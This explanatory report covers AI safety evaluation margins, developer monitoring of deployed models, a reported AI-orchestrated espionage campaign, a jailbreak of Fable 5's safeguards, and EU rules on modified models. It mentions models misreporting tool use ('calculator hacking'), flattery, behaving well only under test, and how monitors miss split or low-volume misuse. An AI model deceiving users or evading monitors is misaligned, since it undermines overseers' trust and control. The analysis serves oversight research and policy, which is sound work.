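METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way. It also warned that reading and repairing failed attempts takes a lot of labour, and that testers can make mistakes when sorting them. Testers overestimate the model if they treat a real limit as spurious, and underestimate it if an easily fixed weakness never appears as a specific failure they could notice.

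### Calculating the margin

Under METR's protocol, testers adjust the measured score for improvements they expect later and compare the adjusted score with the danger level. To set that level, they need to know what probability of catastrophe is acceptable and how likely a model with a given score is to cause one. METR gives the example of a developer that accepts less than a 1% risk of catastrophe over its whole existence, and so might accept less than 0.1% for each of the next few increases in scale.

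The effect of the margin is easiest to see in training compute. Suppose a model trained with 2×10^26 operations would be dangerous when used in the ordinary way, and that later enhancements may be worth a factor of 5, measured as compute-equivalent gain. A smaller model could then reach the danger level with those enhancements, so the alarm has to sound earlier:

alarm level = danger level / expected gain = 2×10^26 / 5 = 4×10^25

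Whether a model trained with 3×10^25 operations sets off the alarm depends on the factor the testers chose. How good their choice was depends on how much the enhancements turn out to improve the model.

| Expected gain | Alarm level | Alarm for this model? | If the real gain is 3 (equivalent to 9×10^25) | If the real gain is 10 (equivalent to 3×10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^26 | No | Correct | Danger missed |
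| 5 | 4×10^25 | No | Correct | Danger missed |
| 20 | 10^25 | Yes | False alarm | Correct |

No factor avoids both kinds of error. A factor of 20 catches the model that becomes dangerous, but it also triggers an alarm for every model between 10^25 and 2×10^26 operations, including many that would never become dangerous. Each false alarm may delay a useful product or make the developer pay for unnecessary safeguards. After several, the people in charge may stop taking alarms seriously.

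A factor of 20 is still easy to reach. Some developers test a model partway through development and then keep training it. METR's protocol considers a fourfold increase in effective training compute before the next test. Combined with enhancements worth a factor of 5, this gives 4 × 5 = 20. Multiplying the two assumes that the enhancements help the larger model as much as the smaller one, which they may not.

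To reduce the burden of false alarms, METR proposed that a developer whose model crosses a cautious early threshold would often pause to build better, more targeted tests before spending heavily on safeguards. This is sensible if the developer designs the new tests honestly. But METR recognized that the developer would be designing them under commercial pressure, just after its model had failed the old ones, so it suggested scrutiny by independent experts.

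Testers can also keep the margin small by letting the result expire. The Forum recommends leaving "buffer room" for better techniques, treating the result as valid for a limited time, or both. If, for illustration, enhancements improved steadily by a factor of 5 a year, the gain over six months would be the square root of 5, or about 2.2, and the alarm could be set at about 9×10^25 operations instead of 4×10^25. An expiry date works only if the developer can still act on a bad result later, so it doesn't suit open-weight models.

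### Where the number comes from

The arithmetic is simple, but nobody has a reliable figure to put into it. Published gains range from 1 to several thousand depending on the enhancement and the task, so a margin that suits programming may be far too small or too large for biology. Few tests measure results in training compute, so most developers would have to set the margin in points on a test.

To allow for later gains, METR's protocol cites METR's experiment with GPT-4, in which better scaffolding raised the success rate by 8 points. A developer that considered 50% on a similar test dangerous might therefore set the alarm at 42%. But both scores in that comparison were uncertain by about 6 points either way. OpenAI's further training had added 26 points, so a developer that tested the model before that training would need an alarm at about 24%. METR matched the difficulty of its tasks to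 the agents of the time, which may have exaggerated the differences between the agents' scores.

Goemans and colleagues think forecasts are most promising for gains from inference compute, because performance often rises with the token budget in a fairly regular way. Gains from tools and harnesses are harder to extrapolate, although researchers can measure the effect of each separately. Goemans and colleagues conclude that developers can't yet base important safety decisions on such forecasts, and the Forum calls such projections "indicative only".

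METR did offer one cautious threshold. It thought a catastrophe unlikely if a model could handle only tasks that take a person less than an hour, even after a fourfold increase in scale. The margin is generous, but it is no reassurance about today's leading models, which AISI estimates can handle hacking tasks that take a person well over an hour.

A more direct approach is to spend what an attacker might spend on improving a model and measure how much its score changes. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) did this for an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, using 8 hours on one high-end chip (less than $36) and no help from a stronger model or a human expert. On 36 test puzzles from a hacking contest for high-school students, the success rate rose by more than 40% relative to a baseline of 58%, to above 81%.

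Part of that gain comes from repeated attempts, since the baseline figure was for a single try. The puzzles are also much easier than a real attack, so a regulator couldn't copy a margin from this result. But it shows that a margin based on one standard run can be too small even for an attacker with very little money. Wei and colleagues want testers to keep increasing the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and to publish evidence that it has. Readers could then look up the likely performance for any budget up to the largest tested, and would have to guess only about techniques that didn't exist yet.

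### What developers disclose

Outsiders can judge a developer's margin only if they know how hard the testers tried to elicit the model's capabilities. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared what eight developers had each reported about elicitation for one model. It judged these accounts against the EU's code of practice, which asks for state-of-the-art methods matched to the abilities of likely attackers.

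| Developer and model | Attempts and computation | Harnesses and tools | Versions that refuse less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits in hacking tests; five attempts in a virology test | Both, in hacking tests and in tests related to weapons | Used in tests related to weapons |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 12 attempts in hacking tests | Tools in hacking tests; harnesses "where relevant" | Used, but OpenAI doesn't specify in which tests |
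| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in hacking tests | Both in hacking tests; harnesses also in tests of AI research and deception | None listed |
| Meta, Llama 4; xAI, Grok-4; DeepSeek, R1; Z.ai, GLM-4.6; Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Two developers could report very different scores for equally capable models if they allow different numbers of attempts. A model with a 5% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt has a 46% chance of at least one success in 12 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. Outsiders can't tell whether the other five companies, listed as "Not mentioned", made any effort. This omission is most serious for open-weight models such as Llama 4 and R1, because nobody can recall them.

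Developers' written policies are also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The paper argues that danger thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%.

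The same pattern held in risk analysis, the part that deals with thresholds. The median score was 17%, and even the best practices combined reached only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. METR's procedure can't work without a defined limit, because testers have to subtract a margin from it.

These percentages measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The standard is also demanding for an industry whose oldest frameworks were only about two years old. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. But they also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why, which is harder to excuse as inexperience.

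### When a model is past the danger level

The whole procedure supports one argument, that a model is safe to release because nobody could do anything terrible with it. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported in January 2025 that researchers expected this argument to fail soon. One reason was how fast models' test scores were rising. LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% at correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts who could search the internet.

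A high score on such a test doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but it means the developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it is incapable of serious harm. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, predicted that such arguments would fail within the year. He was partly right. OpenAI could still make one for gpt-oss in August 2025, but by the following spring Claude Mythos Preview was completing AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

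Once a model is past the danger level, the size of the margin makes no difference. In the earlier example, a model trained with 3×10^26 operations would set off the alarm whether the factor was 2, 5 or 20. A developer may still need a margin below some higher danger level, or for another skill at which the model remains weak. But for a skill already past the danger level, the developer has to show that its safeguards will stop people from using that skill, or stop the model from causing harm by itself.

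Some tests measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and others check whether it deceives its users when it would gain by breaking the rules. In what Redwood calls control evaluations, testers assume that the model is working against them. People play the part of the model and look for ways around the safeguards, such as behaving well only during tests. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that the field was "not at all" ready to rely on tests of safeguards, which were still rudimentary and lacked common standards.

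Arguing that a model is safe because of its safeguards doesn't remove the problem of later gains either. Someone may find a new jailbreak the week after release, just as someone may build a better harness. Stelling and colleagues note that better scaffolds or new methods of attack can make stronger safeguards necessary even if the model itself is no more capable. Safeguards therefore need to be stronger than they must be to hold during testing.

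Open-weight developers can't argue that safeguards make a model safe, because users can remove them. They have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability or adds little to what others have released, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

### Predicting behaviour from past conversations

How well safeguards work depends partly on how a model behaves in ordinary use, which artificial tests may not reveal. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate this behaviour in advance. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes information that identifies users, deletes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. It then counts how often the new answers contain unwanted behaviour, such as lying about using a tool. After release, it can check the prediction by counting the same behaviour in real conversations.

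OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations with its GPT-5 series of reasoning models, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it registered predictions for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour in advance. It made the predictions for the other models after the fact. Across all the models, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour occurred 10 times in 100,000 messages, an error of that size would give an estimate of 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly a factor of 10, which would give an estimate of 100 or 1.

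For changes by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted both direction and size better than OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts. It would also have caught what OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search. OpenAI found no other new kind of misbehaviour in the conversations, so this is a single success, and OpenAI identified it in hindsight.

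Replayed conversations also reduce the risk that a model behaves well because it recognises a test. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, the model labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It recognised traditional tests, such as SWE-bench, almost every time.

Agents are harder to simulate because a new model that repeats an old job with live tools might delete a file or send a message. OpenAI therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses. The company used 120,000 records of its employees' work with GPT-5.4 to predict how coding agents based on GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company. At first, a model that compared real and simulated records could usually distinguish them. Its accuracy fell to little better than chance after OpenAI gave the imitating model the original files and a database of earlier tool responses.

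Outsiders can also make these predictions, though less accurately. When OpenAI tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data. An auditor without access to private conversations could therefore roughly check a developer's claims about common behaviour.

The simulation is useful for detecting failures that are common in everyday conversation, like GPT-4o's flattery, but much less useful for detecting rare disasters. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it.

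It also tests a new model on requests that people made to an old one. When a model improves or gains a new tool, users start making new kinds of requests, which the old conversations don't include. OpenAI found that using its most recent data reduced the error from this mismatch, and that most of the largest errors came from imperfect imitation of the real system. But its data came from a few months of updates within one family of models. Last month's conversations won't include those of a criminal group that builds a new harness around the model a year after release, so the developer still needs a separate estimate of what such a group could achieve.

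## How developers watch a model in use, and what they cannot see

If a criminal group builds a new harness around a closed model a year after release, it still has to send every request to computers that the developer or a cloud partner runs. Monitoring these requests gives the developer a second chance to notice what its release tests missed. But monitoring can't detect a dangerous ability that nobody has used yet.

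### From a request to a flag

Every request produces a usage record. According to *Beyond Training*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Google all report how many tokens go into a model and how many come out. A sudden jump in these numbers might mean that a customer has built a new harness or that a company has started using an agent on its own software, but developers can't tell which from the counts alone.

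Developers find out what requests are about by using classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for particular kinds of harm during a conversation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives the example of a user who seems to be trying to produce spam or malware. Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt to steer the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the model from answering.

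Classifiers also flag harmless conversations. When events in the Middle East got people talking about nuclear weapons, Anthropic found that its nuclear classifier had flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Classifiers can also miss misuse, which is harder to notice. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Each request looks the same in both cases, so a classifier that judges requests one at a time can't tell them apart.

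*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic gets around this. A language model condenses each interaction into a few hundred tokens. It then combines hundreds of these summaries, usually from a single user, into a report that describes the activity, grades its possible harm and cites specific interactions. Anthropic instructs the model to flag obviously harmful use even if nobody has listed that kind of harm, and it found attempts to buy ingredients for explosives this way. The same method cleared the conversations about the Middle East.

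Reports on single users can miss a scheme that involves many accounts. Anthropic has another tool, Clio, that groups similar conversations from many users and shows analysts a description of each group. *Clio* (2024) reports that it uncovered coordinated misuse, such as several accounts generating spam automatically. To protect privacy, however, Clio removes groups with few conversations or few users. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on attacks that extract private information from such tools, gives the example of removing groups with fewer than 50 conversations. A new technique can therefore be missing from the results while only one attacker knows it, which is when a developer would most like to find out about it.

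### From a flag to a decision

A person usually has to check each flag, and without the summaries there would be far too many to read. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations are malicious, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It produces 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

At Anthropic, a reviewer first reads the report on the user. If it suggests a violation, the reviewer reads the interactions it refers to and a random sample of others. This process depends on accurate and complete summaries. When Anthropic staff compared the summaries with the original interactions, they judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether harm had occurred.

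Anthropic can then warn the user or close the account. But a ban leaves the harness on the attacker's machines, where it can work again with a new account, a stolen password or another company's model. So the developer also has to change its safeguards, for example by training a classifier to recognise the new pattern.

How people use a model should also inform the next risk assessment. Sumers and colleagues hope that usage reports will help experts refine their threat models, the assumptions about who might cause harm and how. This is the least defined step in the process. In its 2025 description of its safeguards, Anthropic places capability tests before release and names no amount of observed misuse that would require it to repeat them.

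### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign by a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the framework the attackers built around Claude Code. A human operator entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password. It gave these jobs to separate Claude agents and kept track of the overall attack. The operators also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and to be testing defences. Each job looked legitimate on its own.

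The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work.

Anthropic eventually detected the attackers because of their sustained activity. At the peak, they made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later.) Anthropic then investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it found them, so some of the attackers' accounts may have stayed open for part of that time.

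Anthropic gives no starting date, so readers cannot calculate how long the group worked unnoticed. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says the logs record activity mostly during office hours, none on weekends and a break on a Chinese holiday. The campaign therefore probably lasted more than a week.

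After the investigation, Anthropic improved its classifiers for hacking and began building early-warning systems for autonomous attacks. It also notified the authorities and some of the affected organisations. Its report mentions no new assessment of the model's abilities.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) later compared the group with other attackers among 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year. The group had used Claude for 30 known hacking techniques. The median account had used 16, but some accounts that Anthropic considered low-risk had used more than 30. The group stood out because of its harness, which let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence. The standard catalogue of hacking techniques has no entry for that, so a monitor that looked only for known techniques would have rated the group as fairly ordinary. Anthropic says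 it is now developing signals to detect long autonomous runs and agents that use many connected tools.

Several security experts doubted Anthropic's account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, said the techniques were all off the shelf. He also complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that other organisations could use to recognise the same attackers. Without these, according to *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, defenders couldn't tell whether they had been victims too. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, who called the report a "marketing stunt".

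Most of these doubts concern how much Claude did by itself. Klein concedes that people built the framework, which was the hardest step, and checked Claude's work at several stages. He still thinks the same campaign would have needed about ten people without Claude. Outsiders can't check that estimate because nearly all the evidence is in Anthropic's logs.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, raised another doubt that matters more for monitoring. She found it odd that Chinese spies would use a closely watched American model when they could have built something in private, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. If she is right, the case is weak evidence of how well Anthropic would detect a group that was trying to hide.

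The method also remained in use after the ban. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by August 2026 criminals, activists and other state groups were using similar methods. Anyone can now download agent frameworks, such as PentAGI, that do much of what the group's software did.

### How much misuse goes unnoticed

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a detection rate in its accounts of monitoring. To calculate one, a company would need to know how much misuse it had missed. Sumers and colleagues compared their system's harm grades with human judgments but published no figures, and reviewers could judge only the cases they had seen. A company could have its own testers secretly misuse the live product and count how many the monitors caught, which would measure how well the monitors catch tricks the company already knows.

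Counts of banned accounts don't solve the problem. Guru and colleagues found that the share of attackers with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but the researchers acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed. They also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, and Anthropic devised the risk score itself.

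Misuse of a model can continue for weeks. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their requests would have appeared under the name of a legitimate customer.

Anthropic reports that it found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in the operations it described, apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities. The models' safeguards may have prevented misuse, or attackers may have gone undetected. Fable 5 had also been available for less than three months when the reporting period ended.

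### Use that the developer cannot see

Monitoring is weakest for open-weight models, which people run on their own machines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests that developers look for clues in sources such as the altered versions people publish or the kinds of abuse that appear on similar closed models. Developers can also hide an identifying pattern, called a watermark, in the weights. A watermark doesn't alert anyone to misuse, but *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes it as a way to learn which model was involved after something has gone wrong.

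Some customers of closed models are also hard to monitor. Banks and hospitals, for instance, may have legal reasons not to let an AI company keep their data. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, the company doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the existing safety systems for these customers check each interaction separately, so they can miss an attack visible only across several.

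Anthropic responded by keeping data from its strongest models for at least 30 days, beginning with Fable 5 in June 2026. The rule also applies when customers use these models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. But Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists only Fable and Mythos models, and eligible businesses can temporarily use the Fable models without retention. Almost all the misuse in the September 2026 report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the rule doesn't cover. Anthropic may still have data from customers of those models who don't have zero retention, but if an attacker steals the key of a customer who does, investigators have much less to examine.

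Both companies are looking for a compromise. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI is testing a system that would look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, while keeping none of the customer's data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* proposes letting customers store the data themselves. Anthropic's software would analyse it and send any warnings to the customer's own staff. This should help a bank with a dishonest employee or a stolen key, but it is less useful if the people who receive the warnings are the ones misusing the model.

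Developers also see less when people use a model through another company's product. An app may send requests from thousands of users through a single account, and unless its maker passes on some way to tell users apart, the model's developer can't easily separate one user's requests from everyone else's. The app's maker knows its users better, but may not have the staff or the incentive to investigate them.

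Attackers can also split an operation between different companies' models. If one company's model scans a network and another's writes the code to break in, each company sees only half. Anthropic notes that it can see only how people use Claude. Companies can share warnings, but only after someone finds one half suspicious.

### What outsiders notice first

Anthropic gets some of the missing information from people outside the company. It pays researchers who report jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked passwords. British and American government testers also look for weaknesses in its safeguards. Anthropic values these testers partly for their knowledge of national security, which its own staff may lack.

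These arrangements mostly uncover ways around safeguards. Public leaderboards and code repositories are better places to learn that a model has become more capable. When ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's scores in two harnesses, anyone could see how much the better harness raised the score, without waiting for somebody to misuse the model. A developer can also download a framework such as PentAGI and test its own models in it. But leaderboards mostly measure ordinary skills, and attackers have little reason to publish their best tools.

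Outside researchers can ask a model the same questions every week to find out whether its behaviour has changed. They can't see its private system prompt or the classifiers around it, as *Silent Updates* (2026) points out, so they may notice a change without knowing what caused it. Victims can report incidents, but they often can't tell whether the attacker used AI, let alone which model.

Such reports are useful only if someone receives them and the researchers don't fear being banned or sued. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which compares how transparent developers are, therefore checks whether they have a bug bounty, a policy for disclosing flaws, legal protection for outside testers and a procedure for reporting incidents.

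### Restricting or suspending a released model

A developer that confirms a serious problem can restrict the model, for instance by removing a tool from suspicious accounts or limiting access to approved customers. If an update caused the problem, the developer can return to the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Going back is less useful when the problem comes from a new harness, which may work just as well with the older version. The developer can also suspend access while it investigates, or withdraw the model permanently, but both also affect every honest user.

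The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 began with outside researchers and a government order. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9 with Mythos 5. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. On June 12, the US government used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

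According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no specific reasons. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

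The researchers had found a way to reach something Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block. This changed what they could access, but nothing in this account suggests that the model had become more capable since its release three days earlier. The important question was therefore how much the bypass unlocked.

Anthropic said the bypass gave an attacker very little. It had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a minor bypass would not reach the most dangerous abilities. Every other model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic argued that recalling models over such narrow bypasses would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and its account does not include the government's reasoning. But if the comparison with weaker models is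 right, suspending Fable 5 took little away from an attacker.

The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 became available again on July 1 with a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the safeguards would stop other techniques. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before, and Anthropic passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

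Anthropic also promised the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It describes these as its own commitments, some of which extend earlier work, and does not say the government made them a condition. It opened a programme for outsiders to report ways around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking.

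To make later decisions less arbitrary, Anthropic proposed that companies score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would probably score low on added ability, since weaker models could do the same. It might score higher on ease of use, because Anthropic says it essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. In June, Anthropic had not yet explained how it would combine the four scores into a decision.

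## When a changed model counts as a new one

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July 2026, it put a new classifier in front of the model. If a law attaches duties to a release, the developer has to know whether a change like this makes the model a new product that it must test again. Legislators also have to decide who does the testing, since the company that changes a model is often not the one that trained it.

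The threshold for treating a changed model as new can be too low or too high. If a small change restarts every regulatory duty, a law firm that fine-tunes a model on its own contracts becomes a regulated AI developer. If only an enormous change restarts those duties, a model can become much more dangerous without anyone having to review it again.

### One model for its whole life

A recital in the EU's AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, says that fine-tuning can turn a general-purpose model into a new one. The Act doesn't specify how much change this takes. Sun and colleagues point out that the answer also depends on what a model is, which the Act doesn't clearly define.

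The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the AI Act. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has had the power to fine developers since August 2, 2026.

Almost no change that a developer makes to its own model creates a new one. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run, the long first stage of training, and including everything the developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release. By this reading, GPT-4o remained one model through all five of its major updates.

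The developer of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce its risks continuously while the model is in use, even if the developer calls an update minor. The Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions.

The drawback is that versions with very different abilities can count as the same model. Further training can turn a chat model into a much more capable reasoning model, and the Commission would still treat the result as the old model.

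Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 into line with the EU AI Act. The Commission applies this deadline to such models "throughout their entire lifecycle", so even a much more capable version released in 2026 seems to get the later deadline, provided it comes from the same pre-training run.

### The one-third rule for outsiders

The Commission applies a different rule to someone who modifies another company's model. They become the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third as much compute as training the original.

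For a model trained with 5×10^25 operations, the line is

5×10^25 / 3 ≈ 1.7×10^25

An enhancement that uses 1% of the original training compute takes 5×10^23 operations, about 33 times less than the threshold for a new model. If its compute-equivalent gain is 5, the enhanced model will perform on some tasks like one trained with 2.5×10^26 operations, yet the company that enhanced it takes on none of a model provider's duties.

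The Commission chose a relative line because the same modification costs more on a larger model. For many language models, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. If someone trains all the weights further on D′ new tokens, the cost relative to the original is

(6 × P × D′) / (6 × P × D) = D′ / D

The number of weights cancels out, so for ordinary further training the rule depends on the amount of data. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, an outsider reaches the threshold at 5 trillion. A company that fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens, or roughly 10,000 books, uses one fifteen-thousandth of the original compute.

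Few outsiders use anywhere near a third of a model's original training compute to modify it, since even the most compute-intensive enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed took only 10%. The European Commission expects few modifications to meet the criterion at present and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

The wider test of a significant change could still apply to a modification that uses little compute, such as removing a model's safeguards, which could greatly increase the risk. The European Commission says in its guidelines that each case must be assessed individually. But its *General FAQ* presents the fraction as if it were the whole rule and adds that most fine-tuning will fall outside it. A company that reads the FAQ would reasonably conclude that it had nothing to check.

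The Commission has a sensible reason for setting the threshold high. It argues that the original developer can't be expected to foresee how a very large modification would change the systemic risk, so the modifier should assess it. This implies that the original developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. The arrangement works if developers try the modifications that outsiders are likely to make, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It works less well for open-weight models, which outsiders can keep modifying for years.

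Oddly, the fraction can also make a modifier's legal status depend on whether it knows the original model's training compute. Developers often keep this figure secret, and a modifier who can't find out or estimate it uses a fallback. For a model with systemic risk, the fallback is a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3×10^24 operations. A company that uses 5×10^24 operations to modify the model in the example above therefore becomes a provider only if it can't find out or estimate the original figure.

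Modifying a model can also leave nobody responsible for its systemic risk. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8×10^24 operations, just below the systemic-risk threshold, and another company adds 2.5×10^24. The total of 1.05×10^25 is above the threshold. But the second company added less than the roughly 2.7×10^24 that would make it responsible, and the developer did none of the extra training. Unless the Commission applies its wider test, neither company has to assess the model for systemic risk. Sun and colleagues cite work by Holtman and Chin that raises the same general worry, that certain modified models may be unregulated.

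A modifier whose changed model counts as new usually has to document only the changes and the new training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, however, the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full duties of risk assessment. Customers who fine-tune a closed model through its developer's interface might not count as modifiers, because the developer still controls the weights and the Commission considers that control an important factor.

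### Which computation counts

For models that may pose systemic risk, the European Commission has answered the questions Ball and Ramakrishnan raised about artificial training data and failed experiments. If a developer generates 100 training examples with a model, keeps the best 10 and doesn't make the data public, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. It doesn't have to count failed experiments whose results it threw away, or the tests it ran on the model.

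A developer that trains a small model to imitate a larger "parent" model, a method called distillation, need not count the compute used to train the parent. This could leave a capable small model below the threshold even though its capabilities depend on the parent's more compute-intensive training.

Inference compute therefore counts when the output becomes training data, but not when a customer uses it to solve a problem.

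It is less obvious whether training after release counts toward the AI Act's compute threshold. The Commission takes the broader view that it does, and asks developers below the threshold to track their compute throughout the model's lifecycle in case they cross it later. The Act's recital on compute could suggest a narrower reading, because it mentions activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment".

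The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to simplify it and to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the amendments neither suspended nor deferred the duties for general-purpose models. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* lists guidelines on general-purpose AI dated July 18, 2026, exactly a year after the Commission's guidelines. The date is probably a misprint and not a sign of a revision, since the article describes no change to the one-third rule.

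The amendments also set a different test for high-risk systems already in service when the postponed rules begin. The rules apply to the operator of such a system only if its design changes significantly. A new harness could meet that test even if the weights stayed the same, but the test covers only systems with high-risk uses, so it does not apply to a general coding agent.

### From three times 10^25 to "substantially modified"

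The 2023 US executive order didn't specify how to treat fine-tuning, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that it was unclear whether, or how much, fine-tuning counted towards the order's compute threshold.

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, treated anyone who fine-tuned a covered model as the developer of a new one if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, it treated the result as a derivative of the original, and the original developer kept several duties toward it.

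A fixed line becomes stricter as models grow, while the EU's line rises with them.

| Compute used to train the original | EU line for an outside modifier | SB 1047's line | SB 1047's line as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 3.3×10^25 | 3×10^25 | 30% |
| 2×10^26 | 6.7×10^25 | 3×10^25 | 15% |
| 10^27 | 3.3×10^26 | 3×10^25 | 3% |

The two thresholds are equal for a model trained with 9×10^25 operations, slightly below the size at which SB 1047 would have begun to apply, so the Californian threshold would have been lower for every model in the bill's scope. It would still have missed most enhancements that use little compute. For example, fine-tuning a model of 2×10^26 operations with 1% of its original compute takes 2×10^24 operations, a fifteenth of the Californian threshold.

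SB 1047's advantage was that someone remained responsible for a modified model even when the changes fell below the threshold for a new one. The bill defined modifications so broadly that the original developer had to consider harnesses too. This is a heavy burden on a company that publishes its weights and can't control what others build with them, but it avoids the EU's problem of modified models that nobody is responsible for.

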